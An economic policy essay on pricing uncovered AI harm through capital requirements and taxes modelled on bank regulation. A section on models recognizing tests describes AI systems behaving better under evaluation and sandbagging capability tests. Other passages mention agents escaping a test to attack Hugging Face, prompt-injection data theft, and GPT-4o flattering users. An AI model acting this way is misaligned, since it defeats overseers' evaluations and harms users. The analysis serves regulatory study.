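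The regulator needs to know the probability of a crisis and roughly how much capital each bank would lose in one, but not the bank's investment opportunities or its owners' preferences. Acharya and colleagues estimate that loss from the bank's debt and from how its shares performed on the worst 5% of days for the stock market. Using data up to June 2007, their measure ranks Bear Stearns as the most dangerous large American financial firm, followed by Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch, all of which collapsed or needed a rescue or a buyer in 2008. Acharya and colleagues chose the weights in that ranking by fitting it to the losses that firms suffered in the crisis, so it is weaker evidence that the measure can predict such losses.

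In theory, the tax is easy to adapt to AI by replacing the government, which covers a failed bank's debts, with the victims whom a failed developer can't pay, and setting α, g and c to 1. The first part of the tax then equals the probability that harm exceeds the developer's capital times the average excess, which is the expected uncovered harm in the pricing condition. The second part would matter if many developers could fail together, for instance because their products shared a flaw.

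The estimates are harder to adapt to AI companies. A bank's share price reflects what shareholders expect to lose, which in a banking crisis is a useful guide to how short of capital the bank will be. Uncovered harm from AI is by definition harm that shareholders don't pay for, so there is no reason to expect the share price to reflect it.

### Whether capital costs owners anything

The pricing condition works only if s is well above zero, but a 1958 result by Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller implies that it may not be. They showed that, under ideal conditions, a company's mix of debt and capital doesn't affect its total funding cost. Admati (2015) explains that changing the mix only rearranges the same risk among investors.

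For the small company with $100 million of assets, raising capital from $20 million to $50 million has a carrying cost of $1.8 million a year only if shareholders still expect a 12% return. The same losses are now spread over two and a half times as much capital, so each dollar of it is safer. Under Modigliani and Miller's conditions, the company's total funding cost stays at $7.2 million a year. If lenders still charge 6%, shareholders accept 8.4%, and the carrying cost is zero.

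Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues (2013), in *Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation*, accuse banks and regulators of ignoring this when they call capital expensive. The paper accepts that a bank may pay more for funding when it has more capital, but attributes the extra cost largely to government policy. Tax systems let companies deduct interest but usually not dividends, and lenders accept lower interest from banks that they expect the government to rescue. When a bank gives up these advantages, its owners lose money but taxpayers gain it, so society loses little. *Containing Systemic Risk by Taxing Banks Properly* (2026) also argues that tax rules push banks toward debt. Admati and Hellwig, in *Bank Leverage, Welfare, and Regulation*, argue that a capital requirement even helps banks, by committing them not to borrow more than is good for them.

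Banks disagree. *Five Questions for the Federal Reserve on the GSIB Surcharge*, from two of their trade groups, the Financial Services Forum and BPI, argues that capital is an expensive source of funding and that surcharges can make credit scarcer or more expensive. Some independent evidence supports them. Baker and Wurgler's *Do Strict Capital Requirements Raise the Cost of Capital?* found that over 40 years the shares of safer banks earned higher returns than those of riskier ones, the opposite of what Modigliani and Miller's argument requires. If that pattern holds, making a bank safer doesn't make its capital cheaper. Baker and Wurgler calculate that ten more percentage points of capital might have raised banks' average funding premium from 0.4 points above Treasury yields to between 1.0 and 1.3, an increase of roughly 6 to 9 cents a year for each extra dollar of capital. A New York Times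 profile of Admati, quoted by Cochrane (2014), gives a lower estimate, that the same increase in capital raises loan rates by 0.25 to 0.45 points, or about 2.5 to 4.5 cents per extra dollar.

For pricing harm, it doesn't matter much whether capital is costly for society. A charge that is expensive for the owners and cheap for everyone else is ideal, and a lost tax deduction comes close to that, since the money goes to the government. What matters is the cost to the owners, and the amount of capital depends on it heavily. In the example with the $10 billion and $500 billion accidents, the requirement that makes owners pay the full $600 million is:

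| Carrying cost per dollar | Required capital | Carrying cost per year | Expected damages per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | $5.9bn | $535m | $65m |
| 3% | $16.1bn | $484m | $116m |
| 1% | $45.5bn | $455m | $145m |
| 0.1% | $250bn | $250m | $350m |
| 0 | $500bn | $0 | $600m |

In the last row, only the amount at stake deters the owners, so the requirement has to equal the largest harm the product could do, which is more than twice the cash Anthropic had after its public offering. Overestimating s can also make the requirement too low. If the regulator assumes 3% and requires $16.1 billion, but the true figure is 1%, the owners pay $277 million a year, less than half of the expected harm.

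The estimates above are for banks, and s is probably lower for AI developers, which have no insured deposits to give up. A profitable company that borrows at 6% saves about 1.3 cents of federal tax a year on each dollar of debt, but a company with no taxable profit saves nothing until it has one. A developer whose bonds are below investment grade also pays its lenders a lot for bearing risk, so replacing them with shareholders may cost little. But founders who dread giving up control might consider new shares very costly. A regulator would need a figure for each developer, and each developer would have a reason to exaggerate its own, because the formula requires less capital when s appears higher.

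### Taxing the risk directly

A tax avoids this problem. The government could let a developer choose its own capital and charge it the expected uncovered harm, E[max(H − K, 0)], every year. If the developer in the example had $10 billion of capital, the tax would be 0.1% of $490 billion, or $490 million. Its owners would also expect to pay $110 million in damages, bringing the total to $600 million again. The regulator needs the same estimate of the tail as before, but doesn't need to know what capital costs.

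The tax also raises money, which could compensate victims or pay for supervision. The carrying cost of capital instead goes to new shareholders as a return on their investment, except for any part that is extra tax. Trout describes his indemnity fee as a Pigouvian tax seen from another angle. He would charge it on each large training run and spend the revenue on safety research that the developers help choose.

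Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, include catastrophic risk among the costs that AI companies impose on others, and they list practical advantages of a tax. Governments already know how to assess, collect and audit taxes, and Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority through the budget process, while most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. They also warn that a tax must be based on something measurable and that companies may move their computing to countries without the tax. Electricity use, for example, is easy to measure, but taxing it would give a developer no reason to make a model safer.

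Not all economists who have compared the two instruments for banks prefer the tax. In *Taxation and Regulation of Banks to Manage Systemic Risk*, Coulter, Mayer and Vickers (2013) reason that a bank has to pay for a crisis in advance because it can't pay after the crisis has ruined it. They show that paying into a public rescue fund and having more capital lead to the same result under strict assumptions: all banks suffer their losses at the same time, the money earns the same return whoever manages it, and the government neither adds to the fund nor keeps what is left.

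Where those assumptions fail, the failure mostly favors capital requirements over a levy. Banks that expect a common fund to rescue them may take more risk. A levy also takes cash out of a bank, which becomes more fragile if it borrows to replace that cash. An AI developer has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it paid $490 million a year for ten years without replacing the money, victims would have $4.9 billion less to claim, unless the government set the revenue aside for them. But AI accidents needn't hit every developer at once, and the government is supposed to keep the money from a corrective tax, so the equivalence doesn't hold for the tax described here.

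A regulator could also combine a capital requirement with a tax. *The Taxation and Regulation of Banks*, an International Monetary Fund paper, suggests a possible role for a tax on bank borrowing alongside minimum capital requirements. For AI, the tax would equal the expected uncovered harm minus the carrying cost of the capital. With required capital of $10 billion and a carrying cost of 3%, that is $490 million minus $300 million, or $190 million a year. This seems better than either instrument alone. The capital pays for the smaller accident in full, with courts rather than regulators setting the amount, while the tax charges the company for the expected harm that no court could make it pay for.

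### Harms beyond any payable sum

All of these charges amount to a ban when the harm is large enough. Suppose a regulator puts the cost of a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity at $1 quadrillion, about ten times what the world produces in a year. If a developer has a 0.1% chance of causing it each year, the expected harm is $1 trillion a year. The pricing condition would require $32 trillion of capital, with a carrying cost of $968 billion a year, or roughly 14 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A tax would cost the developer about as much.

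If the estimate is right, a ban may be the correct response. But if the probability is one in 100 million, the expected harm is only $10 million a year, and the charge is trivial. Nobody can yet measure such a probability well enough to choose between these estimates, so the formula would produce a precise figure based almost entirely on a guess. Trout notes that even governments are judgment-proof against existential risks.

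One way around this is to make companies pay more for smaller accidents that are warnings of larger ones. Trout discusses a 2024 proposal by Gabriel Weil, a law professor, for courts to award punitive damages when a harm is correlated with risks that nobody could insure. In the earlier example, courts could add $50 billion to the damages for the $10 billion accident. The regulator could then remove the carrying cost, since 1% of $50 billion is $500 million, the expected harm from the larger accident. The developer would need $60 billion of capital to pay the damages. Trout objects that such awards would be unprecedented and might be unconstitutional, that courts would struggle to estimate the correlation, and that developers might respond by hiring better lawyers.

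Another approach is to charge developers for what they do, whether or not harm follows. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In the model, a catastrophe would harm the loser of the race as much as the winner, so the harm cancels out when each developer compares going first with waiting, and it does not affect the race however large it is. The paper proposes making the leader post money before deployment, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate.

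The forfeited sum can be much smaller than the harm, because it only has to exceed what the developer gains by skipping the certificate. A rich company could post that much. But the scheme needs someone who can tell whether such a system is safe, and a developer that expects to dominate the world economy by deploying first might choose to forfeit the money.

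## Tying the charge to the risk of each AI product

The capital that banks must hold for operational risk is the closest existing model for a charge that rises and falls with a product's risk. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. It includes losses from fraud, hacking, defective products, faulty models and lawsuits.

### The formula for banks

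The current international rule is in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach*. It starts with the business indicator, a measure of size that comes from a bank's income statement and averages three years. The first €1 billion of the indicator counts at 12%, the part between €1 billion and €30 billion at 15%, and anything above that at 18%. The sum is the business indicator component, or BIC. The rule then multiplies it by a factor that depends on past losses:

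capital = BIC × ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years, and e is about 2.718. If LC equals BIC, the multiplier is 1.

A bank with a business indicator of €10 billion has a business indicator component of €1.47 billion, which is 12% of the first billion plus 15% of the other nine. If its losses averaged €200 million a year, its loss component is €3 billion and the multiplier is about 1.25.

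| Average yearly losses | Loss multiplier | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 0.54 | €0.80bn |
| €100m | 1.01 | €1.48bn |
| €200m | 1.25 | €1.84bn |
| €2,000m | 2.56 | €3.76bn |

Cutting a bank's losses from €200 million to €100 million lowers its capital requirement by about €360 million. At a carrying cost of 3%, that saves the owners about €11 million a year, on top of the €100 million in losses they avoid. The charge therefore adds about a tenth to the bank's existing incentive to reduce losses.

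The losses in the formula are the bank's own costs, such as settlements, legal fees and money set aside for claims, and exclude harm the bank never pays for. A regulator who copied the formula for AI would leave out most of the harm that the charge is supposed to make developers pay for. Losses would also be recorded late, because a legal loss enters the record only when the company sets money aside for it. The July attack on Hugging Face would add nothing to OpenAI's record until OpenAI set money aside. A version for AI would have to count estimated harm to outsiders, whether or not anyone had sued.

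American regulators want to do without the multiplier. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), issued in March, would base operational risk capital on business volume. Losses would still count as part of the measure of size, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026). If losses add to the business indicator and the 15% rate applies, an extra euro of average yearly losses would raise the requirement of the bank in the table by 15 cents, compared with about €3 under the multiplier.

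Other regulators have dropped the multiplier too. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*, from an association that pools banks' loss data, lists the European Union, Britain and Australia as ignoring loss history, while Canada, Switzerland and Singapore use it. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority objected that capital rises too slowly when losses are large. In the table, for example, ten times the losses require only about twice the capital. The regulator also argued that one rare disaster is a poor guide to the next, and that old losses become less informative as a bank's business changes.

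### Why past losses say little about a new product

A bank whose only loss in ten years was €2 billion has the same average annual loss as one that lost €200 million every year. If the first bank's size stays the same, its capital requirement stays at €1.84 billion for a decade and then falls to €0.80 billion when the loss drops out of the record, although the bank may be no safer than it was the year before.

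Migueis (2018), in *Is Operational Risk Regulation Forward-looking and Sensitive to Current Risks?*, describes a bias that is harder to fix. After a very large loss, a bank usually leaves the business that caused it or repairs the weakness. It can then argue that the loss is no longer relevant and should be removed from its loss record. But losses from the bank's new activities take years to appear. If regulators keep removing old losses before new ones arrive, the record always understates the risk.

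AI developers could make that argument every few months, each time they retire a model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, estimates that a cycle of development, deployment and learning from use takes about eight months for agents, compared with about ten years for cars. A ten-year record would span about 15 cycles, and models from the early cycles would have little in common with the product on sale. No chatbot developer has a ten-year record anyway, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Under the Basel rule, a bank with less than five years of good data normally has its capital requirement set by size alone.

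Past losses still provide some evidence about the company. The Risk Accounting Standards Board's *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk Sensitivity* (2026) cites a study by Migueis and another Federal Reserve economist, Filippo Curti, which found that a bank's past losses help predict its future ones even after controlling for many of its financial characteristics. They suggest that losses reflect things that are hard to observe directly, such as the quality of a bank's controls and its appetite for risk. The number of past losses predicted future losses better than their size did. For AI, this favors counting a developer's incidents, including small ones, over adding up its damages, and keeping the count when the developer replaces a model.

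Canada's bank regulator, OSFI (2023), lets some smaller banks use their own loss data after five years, but the data can't bring the multiplier below 1 until they have ten good years. A regulator could treat AI developers the same way, raising the charge at once for a bad record but not lowering it for a short clean one.

### Tiers based on revenue

The former trader's essay proposing Basel-style capital for frontier developers sorts models into three tiers and sets capital as a percentage of token revenue, without using loss history. A token is a short piece of text, and developers usually charge business customers by the number of tokens a model reads and writes.

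| Type of model | Evidence of safety | Outputs with formal proof | Capital, as a share of token revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized, for one domain | Verified limits on outputs | More than 80% | 1–3% |
| General frontier model, audited | Passed standard tests and outside attacks | Partial | 5–10% |
| Highly capable black box | Reasoning that nobody can verify, able to act on its own | Low or none | 20–35% or more |

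The essay offers these numbers as an illustration and doesn't base them on loss data. The earlier product that needed $16.1 billion of capital shows how inaccurate they could be. That amount is 35% of token revenue for a developer that earns $46 billion, but 161% for one that earns $10 billion from an equally dangerous product. If holding capital costs 3% a year, even a 35% requirement costs the owners only about 1% of revenue a year.

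Revenue is also a poor measure of exposure. A developer that halves its prices and sells twice as many tokens has the same revenue and about twice as many chances to do harm. Models that a company gives away or has not yet released earn no token revenue.

Tiers also make the capital requirement jump between one tier and the next. A developer with $10 billion of token revenue needs at most $1 billion of capital in the middle tier and at least $2 billion in the top one. If capital costs 3% a year, moving between those tiers changes the developer's annual costs by at least $30 million. As with the steps in the Federal Reserve's surcharge, a developer just above the boundary will work hard to get below it, but one far above it gains little from becoming somewhat safer unless the regulator also rewards improvement within a tier. The essay doesn't explain what would move a model's requirement from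 20% to 35% within the top tier. The Federal Reserve's March proposal would cut the steps in its surcharge from half a percentage point to a tenth of a point, and a regulator could go further for AI by replacing the tiers with a continuous score.

The test for the lowest tier relies on formal proof, which can show that a program does what its specification requires. But most of what a language model writes, such as advice or an email, has no specification to check against, and a program that provably does what its user asked for may still be malware. The essay acknowledges that proof is not the same as alignment and proposes combining it with tests of behavior.

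### What the charge could depend on

A more precise charge could start from how much people use a model and multiply that by risk weights, which would be higher for riskier activities. Bank regulators already do something similar for operational risk. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the American proposal would count income and expenses from investment management at 30% of their value under the Basel standard, because that activity has caused smaller losses. For AI, the weights could depend on a model's autonomy, access to critical systems, dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and on its developer's incident record, though regulators can measure some of these much better than others.

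**Usage** is the easiest to measure because developers already count tokens and requests to bill their customers. Trout and colleagues prefer such counts to a company's size or revenue. But risk doesn't rise in proportion to usage. Their indexes, built from public data, show incidents roughly doubling each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year. Over the two years, incidents rose about fourfold and usage about twentyfold, so a fixed charge per token would have collected about five times as much per incident by the end. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and combine very different kinds of incident. The regulator would have to reset the charge per token often, and counting incidents would not show whether they were becoming more severe.

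An agent's **autonomy** is visible in its logs, which record whether it only recommends actions or carries them out, how often it changes outside systems or spends money, and when a person has to approve. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses such logs to compute a risk score that rates each action on whether anyone can reverse it, how far the damage could spread and how uncertain the outcome is, among other things. On 5,000 logs from coding agents, the score ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that read the raw sequence of actions reached 68%. Whether an action could be reversed mattered most. So a regulator can observe autonomy fairly well, but its link to actual failures is still weak.

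**Access to critical systems** is easy to check in any one deployment, because permissions are software settings. Trout and colleagues mention a simple "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three permissions: to read material from untrusted sources, to see private data, and to communicate with outsiders or make important changes. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page then can't use the agent to steal private data and send it out.

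But customers, not developers, usually decide what an agent can access. Xu and colleagues point out that an action that is harmless when an analyst only reads files can be catastrophic in a financial workflow. They simulated a group of customers who all paid the same price to insure the same agent. The low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, and the financial customers got an implicit subsidy of up to $55,000. A charge that gives each AI model a single risk weight would likewise discourage safe uses by overcharging for them, and undercharge for dangerous ones.

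A regulator therefore needs data on how customers use a model. Developers that run models on their own servers have much of it, including which tools an agent calls, whether the customer has switched off the content filter, and whether an agent bought for customer support has begun to give financial advice. Collecting this data raises privacy questions, but averages across many customers might be enough to set a risk weight. A developer that publishes a model for customers to download and run themselves can't see any of this.

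Specialists, including the evaluation group METR and government institutes in the United States and Britain, test AI models for dangerous capabilities. Such tests can show what a model is able to do. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, unveiled in April 2026, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Such tests help estimate how bad an incident could be, but not how often one will happen, which also depends on who gets access to the model and what they want. Capabilities also arrive suddenly, so a charge that the regulator updates once a year could be wrong for months after a new release.

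**Safeguards** vary a lot, even between similar models. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from comparable models by different companies and got very different results, largely because the safeguards differed. Testers can measure how well safeguards work by attacking the system. Some defenses against planted instructions are strong by design because they keep the agent's commands separate from the data it reads, while others look for suspicious patterns that an inventive attacker can avoid. But a good result goes out of date quickly, since attacks change from month to month, and some standards already require new tests every quarter.

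The incident record is the weakest input today. Public databases rarely include the cost of an incident. Many lawsuits end in private settlements, companies have little reason to report near misses, and a failing agent may keep producing plausible but wrong results that nobody notices. Xu and colleagues note that there is no history yet of settled insurance claims for AI agents. A regulator could get better data than researchers have by requiring companies to report incidents. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to report severe incidents, though mostly to the authorities rather than the public.

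### When a model recognizes a test

A risk weight that depends on a model's behavior in tests may also understate the model's risk, because frontier models often detect that they are being tested and may then behave better than they would with real customers.

Suppose an agent takes a harmful shortcut in 5% of difficult tasks. Testers run 1,000 such tasks, but the agent recognizes 900 of them as tests and behaves perfectly in those. It takes the shortcut in 5 of the other 100, so the testers measure a failure rate of 0.5%. A capital charge proportional to that rate would be 90% too low. A new version that recognized 980 of the tests would appear safer, with one failure in 1,000, although its behavior with customers had not improved.

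If the testers know which tests the agent recognized, they can ignore those and get the right rate of 5 in 100. But with only 100 tests left, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 11%. Testers often won't know which tests to ignore, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Capability tests can have the same problem if a model deliberately does worse when it suspects that a high score would have consequences.

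Even perfectly realistic tests can't establish that a very rare failure is rare enough. If testers see no failures in n independent runs, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Suppose a product performs 100 million tasks a year and one in 10 million ends in serious harm. That is ten serious accidents a year, but testers would need about 30 million runs without a failure to rule out a rate that high.

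A spending limit enforced by ordinary software works the same way whether or not the agent thinks it is being tested, which is a reason to give more weight to safeguards that don't depend on the model's cooperation. Logs from real use are better evidence than tests, but they are available only after the product is on sale. A cautious regulator could let bad test results raise the charge right away and let good ones lower it only after real use had confirmed them. The developer would then pay for the uncertainty during the first months, when there is the least evidence.

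### Heavy tails

Even with good measurements of all these inputs, the regulator would still need to know how fast large losses become rarer as they get larger. Statisticians often describe rare disasters with a Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible loss is $1 million, the probability that a year's loss exceeds x million dollars is

(1/x)^α

where α is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail, with a larger share of the total harm in the rarest events. The once-in-1,000-years (99.9%) value-at-risk is 1,000^(1/α) million dollars. The average loss is α/(α − 1) million dollars if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

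| Tail index | Average yearly loss | Value-at-risk | Expected shortfall | Share of average loss from the worst year in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2m | $32m | $63m | 3% |
| 1.5 | $3m | $100m | $300m | 10% |
| 1.1 | $11m | $534m | $5,870m | 53% |
| 1 | Infinite | $1,000m | Infinite | Undefined |

When the tail index falls from 2 to 1.1, the average loss rises by a factor of 5.5, value-at-risk by a factor of 17 and expected shortfall by a factor of 93. A regulator therefore needs an accurate estimate of the index, but a few years of data are almost no help. With an index of 1.1, losses above $100 million account for 63% of the average loss, yet a company has about a 94% chance of going ten years without one. Judged on their loss records, most developers would look much safer than they were, and the few that had suffered such a loss would look much riskier than they were.

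Suppose a regulator had ten yearly losses and estimated the index from them at 1.1. The 95% confidence interval for the true index would run from about 0.53 to 1.88, so value-at-risk could be anywhere from $40 million to nearly $500 billion. With 100 yearly losses, the range would narrow to between about $180 million and $2.2 billion, but no AI product could stay unchanged for a century. Pooling losses from many developers would produce more data, but it would treat very different products as if they were alike.

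At an index of 1 or below, the pricing condition has no solution, because the expected uncovered harm is infinite however much capital the company has, and no carrying cost can equal it. Real harm has some upper limit, but then the answer depends on where the regulator sets that limit. With an index of 0.8, the expected loss is $75 million a year if the limit is $1 trillion and about $310 million if it is $1 quadrillion.

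Nobody has the data to estimate this index for AI losses, but Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail is getting heavier. In 2022, a typical case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, was suing Google over false statements in its AI search results, which the company says cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families had also begun to file wrongful-death suits against AI developers. These cases show that the worst losses have grown, but part of that growth comes from greater use. When people use a product twenty times as much, they see more of its rare failures, even if the distribution of losses stays the same.

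### One model, many customers

An AI developer's customers all use the same few models, so a flaw in one model can hurt every customer at once, whereas a bank's borrowers mostly get into trouble for unrelated reasons.

Suppose 10,000 businesses use an agent, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of it. If the failures are unrelated, about 100 businesses have one each year, and their total loss is close to $100 million. It exceeds about $130 million, the 99.9% value-at-risk, only once in 1,000 years. If the failures all come from a single shared flaw, the businesses lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other year. The expected loss is $100 million a year either way, but the 99.9% value-at-risk is more than 75 times as high when the flaw is shared.

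Xu and colleagues give a formula for this. If a shared failure has probability q, the variance of the average loss per customer doesn't fall to zero as the number of customers grows. It approaches

q(1 − q)(S − I)²

where S is the average loss per customer when the shared failure happens, and I is the average loss when it doesn't. In the example S is $1 million, I is zero and q is 1%, so the standard deviation stays at about $99,500 per customer however many customers there are. With unrelated failures, it would drop to about $1,000 for 10,000 customers.

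On its own, each business in the example would need $1 million to cover a loss that happens more often than once in 1,000 years. Adding up these amounts for all 10,000 businesses gives $10 billion, which is exactly the right amount of capital if the failures come from a shared flaw, but far too much if they are unrelated. A regulator should therefore give a developer no discount on the charge for having many customers, at least for the kinds of failure that could start in the model itself.

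One shared flaw appeared in 2025, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable. It withdrew the update about a week later, after users found that the model flattered them and reinforced delusions. Three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use, according to Trout and colleagues. They say the danger is reduced because each developer offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and because most companies that build products on these models keep a backup from another developer. A backup helps when a model stops working, but it can't undo payments that a faulty model has already made. Some flaws also affect models from different developers, such as a weakness that lets the same trick get around the safeguards of every leading model. A regulator who looked at each developer separately would underestimate the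 damage from such flaws.

### A flat amount or a calculated one

With so much uncertainty, a regulator might prefer to set one amount for every company, as California did for driverless cars. A 2012 law requires companies to show, before testing the cars on public roads, that they can pay $5 million in damages through insurance, a bond or their own funds. The rule is clear and costs almost nothing to enforce, but the amount is the same for a company with one car as for a company with a thousand, and driving more safely doesn't lower it.

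In the United States, a rocket launch company must have insurance or other funds to cover the "maximum probable loss," which the Federal Aviation Administration calculates for each licensed activity. For harm to the public, this is the largest loss that has at least a one-in-10-million chance of happening. The law caps this requirement at $500 million. A launch over the ocean requires less coverage than one that passes near a city, so companies have a financial reason to choose the safer route.

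Both are financial responsibility requirements, not capital requirements, but a regulator could set a capital charge using either method. The launch calculation works because engineers know how much fuel a rocket carries, where the pieces could fall and how many people live there. There is no comparable way to map where a general-purpose model could cause harm or how many people it could affect. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 30 million runs without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in 10 million, even if the model recognized none of the runs as tests.

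For an agent with a narrow job, the maximum loss is often easy to calculate. Suppose 5,000 businesses use an agent that can pay up to $10,000 of bills a day for each of them, and the developer can find and stop a flaw that affects all of them within two days. The agent can pay out at most $100 million by mistake. The developer can halve that figure by stopping flaws within one day or by lowering the daily spending limit to $5,000. The regulator can check both changes without knowing the probability of a failure, and an agent that recognizes tests can't make the limit look lower than it is.

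Capital equal to the maximum loss would cover every accident of this kind in full. Owners would pay somewhat more than the expected harm, because they would pay full damages plus the carrying cost of the capital, which at 3% is $3 million a year for this agent. The excess seems reasonable in exchange for a charge that nobody has to guess, and a developer can reduce it by accepting tighter limits.

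Xu and colleagues similarly argue that an insurer can price an agent with a defined role and limited permissions, but not an unrestricted general-purpose one. A regulator could calculate the charge for agents with enforceable limits and use judgment to set a much larger one for models without them. Developers would then have a reason to sell more of their products with limits. But the calculated charge would be accurate only if the limits held. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to stay inside a test, and a maximum loss based on that assumption would have been wrong.

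## Keeping companies from understating their risk

A developer knows more about its products than any regulator does, because it has the logs, the failed tests and the unreleased models. A regulator short of data will want to use the developer's own risk estimate, but the developer pays less if that estimate is low. For the earlier product that needed $16.1 billion of capital, halving the estimated probability of the worst accident lowers the requirement to $8.6 billion. That saves the owners $225 million a year in carrying cost, even if the product is no less dangerous.

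Bank regulators took the risk that banks would understate their risk when they adopted Basel II, the 2004 version of the international capital rules. It let large banks calculate capital for their loans using risk estimates from their own internal models, once a supervisor had approved the models. Economists have since compared those estimates with actual losses and with each other.

### What banks did with their own models

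The main input to the Basel formula for loans is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses Germany's gradual introduction of the rule to compare banks' estimates of this probability. From 2007, supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time, so a firm could have one loan from a bank whose estimate determined that bank's required capital and another from a bank whose estimate did not count yet. Both banks were estimating the same probability, but for the same firm in the same year, the estimates that counted were 22% to 29% lower, which cut the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

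Borrowers also defaulted more often than the approved models predicted. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The banks seem to have known about the risk, because they charged higher interest on these loans than on loans whose models were still awaiting approval.

The banks apparently did not lower their old estimates, which stayed about the same when a loan moved to the new rule, so a supervisor looking for doctored numbers would probably have found none. The bias was larger in new loans. In 2009, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before it.

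Approval also made banks in other countries look safer. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. They estimate that approval lowered the average bank's ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets from 0.515 to 0.486. That was enough to raise its reported capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

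The fall in reported risk might have innocent explanations. Banks might have moved into safer loans, or the models might have measured risk better than the crude categories they replaced, or simply been bad. Mariathasan and Merrouche think manipulation explains part of the fall, because it was concentrated among banks with little capital and was smaller in countries with stronger outside audits. Before banks failed or needed a rescue, their reported risk rose if they still used the standard formula, but fell if they were short of capital and had an approved model. There is less evidence against a move into safer loans. Few banks published detailed loan data, and in that small sample the overall effect was no longer statistically significant, though it persisted for banks with little capital.

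American regulators collect several banks' risk estimates for the same syndicated loan, a loan that a group of banks makes together. In *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared 15 banks' estimates for 14,870 of these loans. One bank's default probabilities averaged 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. The gap between weakly and strongly capitalized banks reached a percentage point, which could change the required capital for a typical loan by about a third. The weakly capitalized banks' estimates also explained the interest rates they charged less well, so these banks seem to have left out information they had.

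Some of the disagreement may be honest. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) also found large differences among nine big American banks, but only a few banks had default probabilities that were consistently high or low. The evidence on which loans banks misreport is mixed. Behn and colleagues find the most bias in loans to the safest borrowers, while Plosser and Santos find it in loans to riskier ones. Both papers explain their result by the same curve in the Basel formula. Because that explanation would fit either result, it is weak evidence that the misreporting is deliberate.

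Trading risk is easier to check, because a bank's reported value-at-risk can be compared with its profit or loss each day. If the value-at-risk is the loss that the bank should exceed on one day in 100, a bank that reports accurately should average about 0.63 "exceptions" (days with a larger loss) in a quarter of 63 trading days, however risky its trading is. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations from some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada. The average was 0.54 exceptions per quarter overall, but 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009.

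Falling markets explain part of that rise. But a bank whose equity fell by one standard deviation had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, after controlling for the bank and for market conditions in that quarter. The link was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed accurate reports.

In all four studies that link bias to capital, the banks with the least capital understated their risk the most, though none of these economists could observe what bankers intended. Banks were also easier to check than AI developers would be, because their estimates could be compared with outcomes for thousands of borrowers and about 250 trading days a year.

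### A penalty that makes honesty cheapest

Regulators already penalize banks for too many trading exceptions, which are days when losses exceed the reported value-at-risk. They multiply the reported value-at-risk by 3 to get the capital requirement, and the multiplier rises to a maximum of 4 for a bank with ten or more exceptions in a year. This penalty is too weak to deter banks from understating their risk. A bank that reported half its true value-at-risk would have about 30 exceptions a year if its results followed a bell curve, yet even with the top multiplier it would need only two-thirds as much capital as if it had reported honestly. Deterring it would require another threat, such as the regulator withdrawing approval of its model.

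Migueis (2017), in *Forward-looking and Incentive-compatible Operational Risk Capital Framework*, proposes a penalty large enough to make honesty the cheapest policy. Each bank reports r, the loss it expects to stay within with probability a, and holds that much capital for the year. If its actual loss x is larger, it must hold extra capital the year after. Its total is

r + max(x − r, 0)/(1 − a)

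If a is 95%, then 1 − a is 0.05, and each dollar of loss above the report adds $20 of capital.

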